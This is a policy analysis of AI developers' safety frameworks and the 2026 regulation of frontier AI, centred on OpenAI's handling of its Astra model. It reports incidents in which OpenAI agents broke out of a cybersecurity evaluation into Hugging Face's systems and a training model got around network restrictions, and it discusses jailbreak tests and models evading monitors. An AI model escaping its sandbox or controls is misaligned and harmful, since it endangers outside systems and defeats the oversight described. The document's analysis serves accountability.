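In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test of the halt rule came in August, with a different model called Astra.

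On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Three days later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

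On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It was continuing some training and testing of Astra under the new controls.

OpenAI settled Astra's classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), designating the model Critical, its first at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI stated in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and that four days earlier it had restarted a large training run it had paused. It had been holding back such runs for future versions of Astra.

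OpenAI supported the release with its own test results. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but about one in twelve attempts to trick Astra still succeeded, so the case for release also depends on the other layers of protection. The simulation also covers a type of misconduct that OpenAI already knew to look for. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then widen access for defenders.

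OpenAI could argue that it followed the halt rule. Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, and by then the company had described the safeguards it thought such a model needed. The rule requires only that OpenAI specify suitable safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is suitable.

That reading greatly weakens the rule. OpenAI had no published Critical standard while it suspected that Astra was Critical, and it kept developing the model where it considered the new controls good enough. It attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, and none of the three posts mentioned the rule. It also did not update the framework first, although it had expected to. OpenAI therefore reinterpreted a rule to halt development as a rule to pause only the work that fell short of its new security requirements.

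This may have been a sensible way to manage the danger, because some of the work that continued was safety research, and researchers cannot learn to control a model without testing it. But an outsider who had read version 2 could not have predicted this approach. The case also supports the concern about timing behind FAS's advice to stop well short of Critical, because Astra's abilities arrived before OpenAI had written the rules for them.

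### A rewrite without a new version

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced a separate document on its legal duties. On 18 August, it wrote that it needed something broader and would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one reason for the change was that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same mistake could happen under Version 2, because OpenAI uses forecasts to decide which models to examine during development. The company now monitors far more of its training, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the training being monitored.

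In its 28 September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make its own safety cases as rigorous as theirs, and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

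OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and external release. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The SAG, overseen by the board's safety committee, "may" review these decisions, so its role in any particular case is uncertain. OpenAI also confirmed that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

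The new approach depends less on capability levels and more on how models behave. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives an example from the November post. On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. That stop appears to have been broader than anything OpenAI did when it found that Astra might be Critical.

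OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by December 2026, so version 2 remained the formal policy, while blog posts described much of what the company did. This is a step back by FAS's criteria, because changes to the framework have to go through the SAG, but OpenAI has made no such promise about changes to practices it has described only in a post.

It is also unclear who now does the work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

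According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. Such a reorganisation would not violate version 2, which assigns duties to the SAG, the leadership and the board committee and no longer requires the monthly reports expected from the team under the beta. But somebody still has to notice dangers that span more than one subject, such as a model that is good at both hacking and acting alone.

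### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2026, six months before the Astra case, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked the required safeguards. It made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). FAS had worried that the emergency exception would undermine the pledge, but Anthropic did not need to invoke the exception because it could amend the policy.

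OpenAI kept its halt rule but applied it loosely, while Anthropic rewrote its own. Anthropic's approach is more transparent because anyone can compare the old and new texts, but it leaves the company with a weaker commitment. Both companies relaxed their promises as the models became more capable, which is when FAS had wanted them to keep those promises.

The policies of other large developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, have much in common with these two. METR surveyed the industry's policies and listed their common elements. One was a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer can put the right safeguards in place. Others were tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

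Some of the resemblance comes from borrowing. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria and that its two reports paralleled a practice in Anthropic's updated RSP. METR cautioned that each policy still reflects a distinct approach to risk. METR's survey compares what companies have written, and readers could tell little from the wording of OpenAI's halt rule about how the company would treat Astra.

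## From voluntary promises to outside audits and law (2024 to 2026)

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also argued that safety frameworks, however good they became, could not and should not replace government action. A framework binds only the company that adopts it, and only for as long as the company chooses.

### Private commitments and public policy

The argument starts from structural risk and the comparison with climate change, where each polluter can truthfully say its own share makes little difference. FAS thought AI developers might likewise overlook how their systems interact with others across society. Under its framework, a company tests its own model. If twenty developers each released a model that made online fraud slightly cheaper to commit, every model could pass its developer's tests and the combined effect could still be serious.

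The analogy has limits. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes and add them up, but nobody has such a unit for harm from AI. A single model could also cause some of the catastrophes that the frameworks cover, such as a biological attack, so one company's precautions can do a lot of good in those cases. The analogy fits competition between developers better. A developer that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit and rivals may take its customers.

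FAS also worried that frameworks could weaken the pressure for regulation. If developers look careful, policymakers may leave safety to them, even where private gain conflicts with the public interest. The frameworks are voluntary, so nobody can enforce them, even if their thresholds are precise.

Events since then give the worry about regulation only mixed support. *United States*, a lawyer's overview by Tam of the new rules for AI developers, describes a federal government that has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards. But it is hard to blame the frameworks for that. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk that China will catch up. He could have given the same reasons if no company had published a framework. Several states,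 meanwhile, made the frameworks compulsory.

### What FAS proposed

The March 2024 report made four proposals that go beyond advice to OpenAI and Anthropic:

- Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations should have a safety framework. The cut-off should change as algorithms become more efficient.
- NIST and other standards bodies should work out how to measure AI risk, and NIST should help to create and test model evaluations.
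- Standards bodies should develop best practices for evaluations, including guidance for third-party auditors.
- Policymakers should adapt rules from other high-risk technologies, such as nuclear power.

These proposals are directions for further work. FAS did not design an audit regime or draft a statute, and it left open who would approve auditors, which records they could demand and what would happen to a company that failed an audit. The nuclear proposal is the least developed. FAS thought regulators might eventually impose limits on risk, as they do for nuclear technology, but the measurement work would have to come first.

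The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was more specific in August 2024, when it commented on NIST AI 800-1, draft federal guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Its *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*, which also appears on Titus's page, objected to a difference in the draft's wording. The draft told developers to "adjust or halt further development" when the risk was theft of a model, but only to "plan to adjust" their strategies when the risk was misuse in general.

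FAS asked NIST to mention halting in both places. It also wanted developers to document how they would decide that a risk had become unmanageable, considering how severe and likely the harm was and whether safeguards were feasible. Many developers had already promised at the AI summit in Seoul that May not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

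In its comment, FAS praised NIST for specifying what developers should document under each practice, because this would give outside auditors records to check. Stopping criteria written in advance would also have given outsiders something to compare with OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026. But developers could ignore NIST's guidance, and FAS repeated that voluntary guidance was no substitute for regulation.

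Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the federal programme to which FAS had addressed its March report, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the order's requirement that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report their safety tests to the government.

### Outside checks in OpenAI's own frameworks

Without a law, outsiders could examine OpenAI's work only as far as OpenAI allowed. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised independent audits of its Scorecard results and safeguards, at a frequency set inside the company. In both worked examples, it promised the audit only "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

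In version 2, OpenAI offered outside testing instead, on looser terms. Third parties would evaluate a model's capabilities if OpenAI decided that a deployment warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". They would stress-test the safeguards if OpenAI thought this was warranted and good testers were available. The SAG could also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

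The change is larger than it looks because audits and tests check different things. An outside tester may discover that a model can help with a cyberattack but may not learn whether the SAG saw the result, whether the CEO overrode its advice or whether the published account is accurate. In the beta, OpenAI at least promised a check on the accuracy of its reports, but it set no minimum frequency, so it could have kept the promise with very few audits.

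### What became binding

The first laws to cover safety frameworks came from the European Union and from US states.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models, with stricter duties where the model poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models, secure them and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
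| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on a similar definition | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Transparency, a safety framework, incident reports and a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits from 2028 |

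The European Union also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the Act by following it.

The maximum penalties are much higher in the European Union than in California or New York. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be less than an hour's revenue. The state laws therefore have to work mainly through publicity, whistleblowers and the risk of later lawsuits.

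The 10^26 figure came from Executive Order 14110, so the fact that FAS had also suggested it does not show that FAS influenced the states. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) traces SB 53's approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and says that SB 53 later inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Under that approach, the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later laws without setting rules that may soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise recommends starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

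SB 53's drawback is that it holds a company to a policy the company writes itself. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A company that promises little can comply easily, and a legal duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer. SB 53 would have let California act on a clear breach of OpenAI's published framework, but it would not have made OpenAI write a stricter one.

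### Audits, compulsory and optional

California's SB 1047, which passed both chambers in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 followed in September 2025 without an audit requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the new law and that provisions on safety and liability had been traded away.

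Two further California laws deal with auditors instead of requiring audits:

- SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations". A developer may hire one, and if somebody later sues over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to liability but does not settle it. The criteria for approving these organisations are due by 1 May 2027.
- AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of people who carry out AI audits, with rules on independence and reporting, from 2029.

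Both address the doubt that OpenAI raised in the beta about finding qualified auditors. SB 813 also gives developers a reason to pay for an audit, because a good result may help them in court. The same incentive could lead them to look for the most lenient auditor, so the approval criteria matter a great deal. Illinois avoids part of this problem by making audits mandatory, but someone still has to stop developers from choosing friendly auditors.

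The federal government again relied on voluntary commitments in September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), described the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is broader than version 2's offer of outside testing, but nobody can enforce it in court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed it and, InfoCom reports, warned that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

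Congress could still override the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to displace state AI laws, none of them by statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The administration also intervened in Utah, where a Republican legislator had proposed public safety plans and incident reports for developers above 10^26 operations. His bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

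The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports, the areas that the state laws cover. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the bill should stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, but that the states may still move faster than Congress. California has already started, publishing recommendations for new legislation on 18 November. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the recommendations include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies.

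### What the law made OpenAI write down

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, illustrates the effect of legal duties. It is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework the EU Code requires.

The most obvious difference from the Preparedness Framework is the lower threshold for harm. The new document includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, while in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework the threshold is thousands of deaths. The new figures follow SB 53.

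OpenAI also had to cover dangers for which version 2 set no threshold. The document's loss-of-control category includes a model evading its developer's controls, and conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The wording about those crimes comes almost directly from the California statute. The category has three tiers, and a model reaches the second if it can reliably escape detection across a variety of tests, including tests that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

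The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that its signatories must address. This led OpenAI to acknowledge the risk in a formal policy, a year after it had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or interference in elections. It has not yet set tiers for this category, or a level of persuasive ability at which it must hold a model back, and it says that its approach is still at an early stage. It prefers monitoring use after release to testing models beforehand.

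The procedural duties are firmer. OpenAI must assess the framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether its risk report needs an update. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, so a regulator knows which company to pursue. The Preparedness Framework never made that clear.

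The document is weak on outside checks. OpenAI "may" seek help from external experts, including independent evaluators, but the document doesn't specify when it must. The EU Code is stricter. Signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search has found no suitable evaluator. The second exception resembles the condition in OpenAI's beta, except that under the Code the company has to search first.

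The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The Hugging Face break-in, one of the year's most serious incidents, began in an internal evaluation, at the edge of what the document covers.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on AI development within hours of each other. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, asked for legislation and set out five rules in an essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the essay as a warning against letting big technology companies regulate themselves. Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry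 out compulsory tests, and evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily.

His proposals go much further than SB 53 or Anthropic's practice. Anthropic planned to try a waiting period of only 14 days. The gap illustrates the argument from competition, since a company that waited 90 days could lose its lead to rivals that did not wait.

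Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, described the same difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the company increasingly made important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. They cited OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which had come "at a real competitive cost". They proposed that shared standards should set changing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and should require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

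OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. OpenAI called it the closest thing it had to a measure of a model's IQ and decided to publish its own progress on it. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing. According to People Matters, the proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress and of monitoring.

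A common number would make it easier to compare companies than the verbal thresholds FAS criticised do. But perplexity scores depend on the text used, so developers would have to agree on a test, and a good score does not show whether a model can build a weapon or escape its controls. Further training can also make a model better at particular tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore have to rely heavily on the other evaluations, and it accepted that interpreting the standards would take some judgment.

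OpenAI did not say who would make that judgment. The post asks every leading developer to make the same commitment, but it proposes no law, no independent body to check the results and no penalty for a company that goes ahead anyway. Shared standards could reduce the disadvantage of being careful, which is part of the problem FAS described in 2024, but they would still depend on each developer's willingness to follow them.
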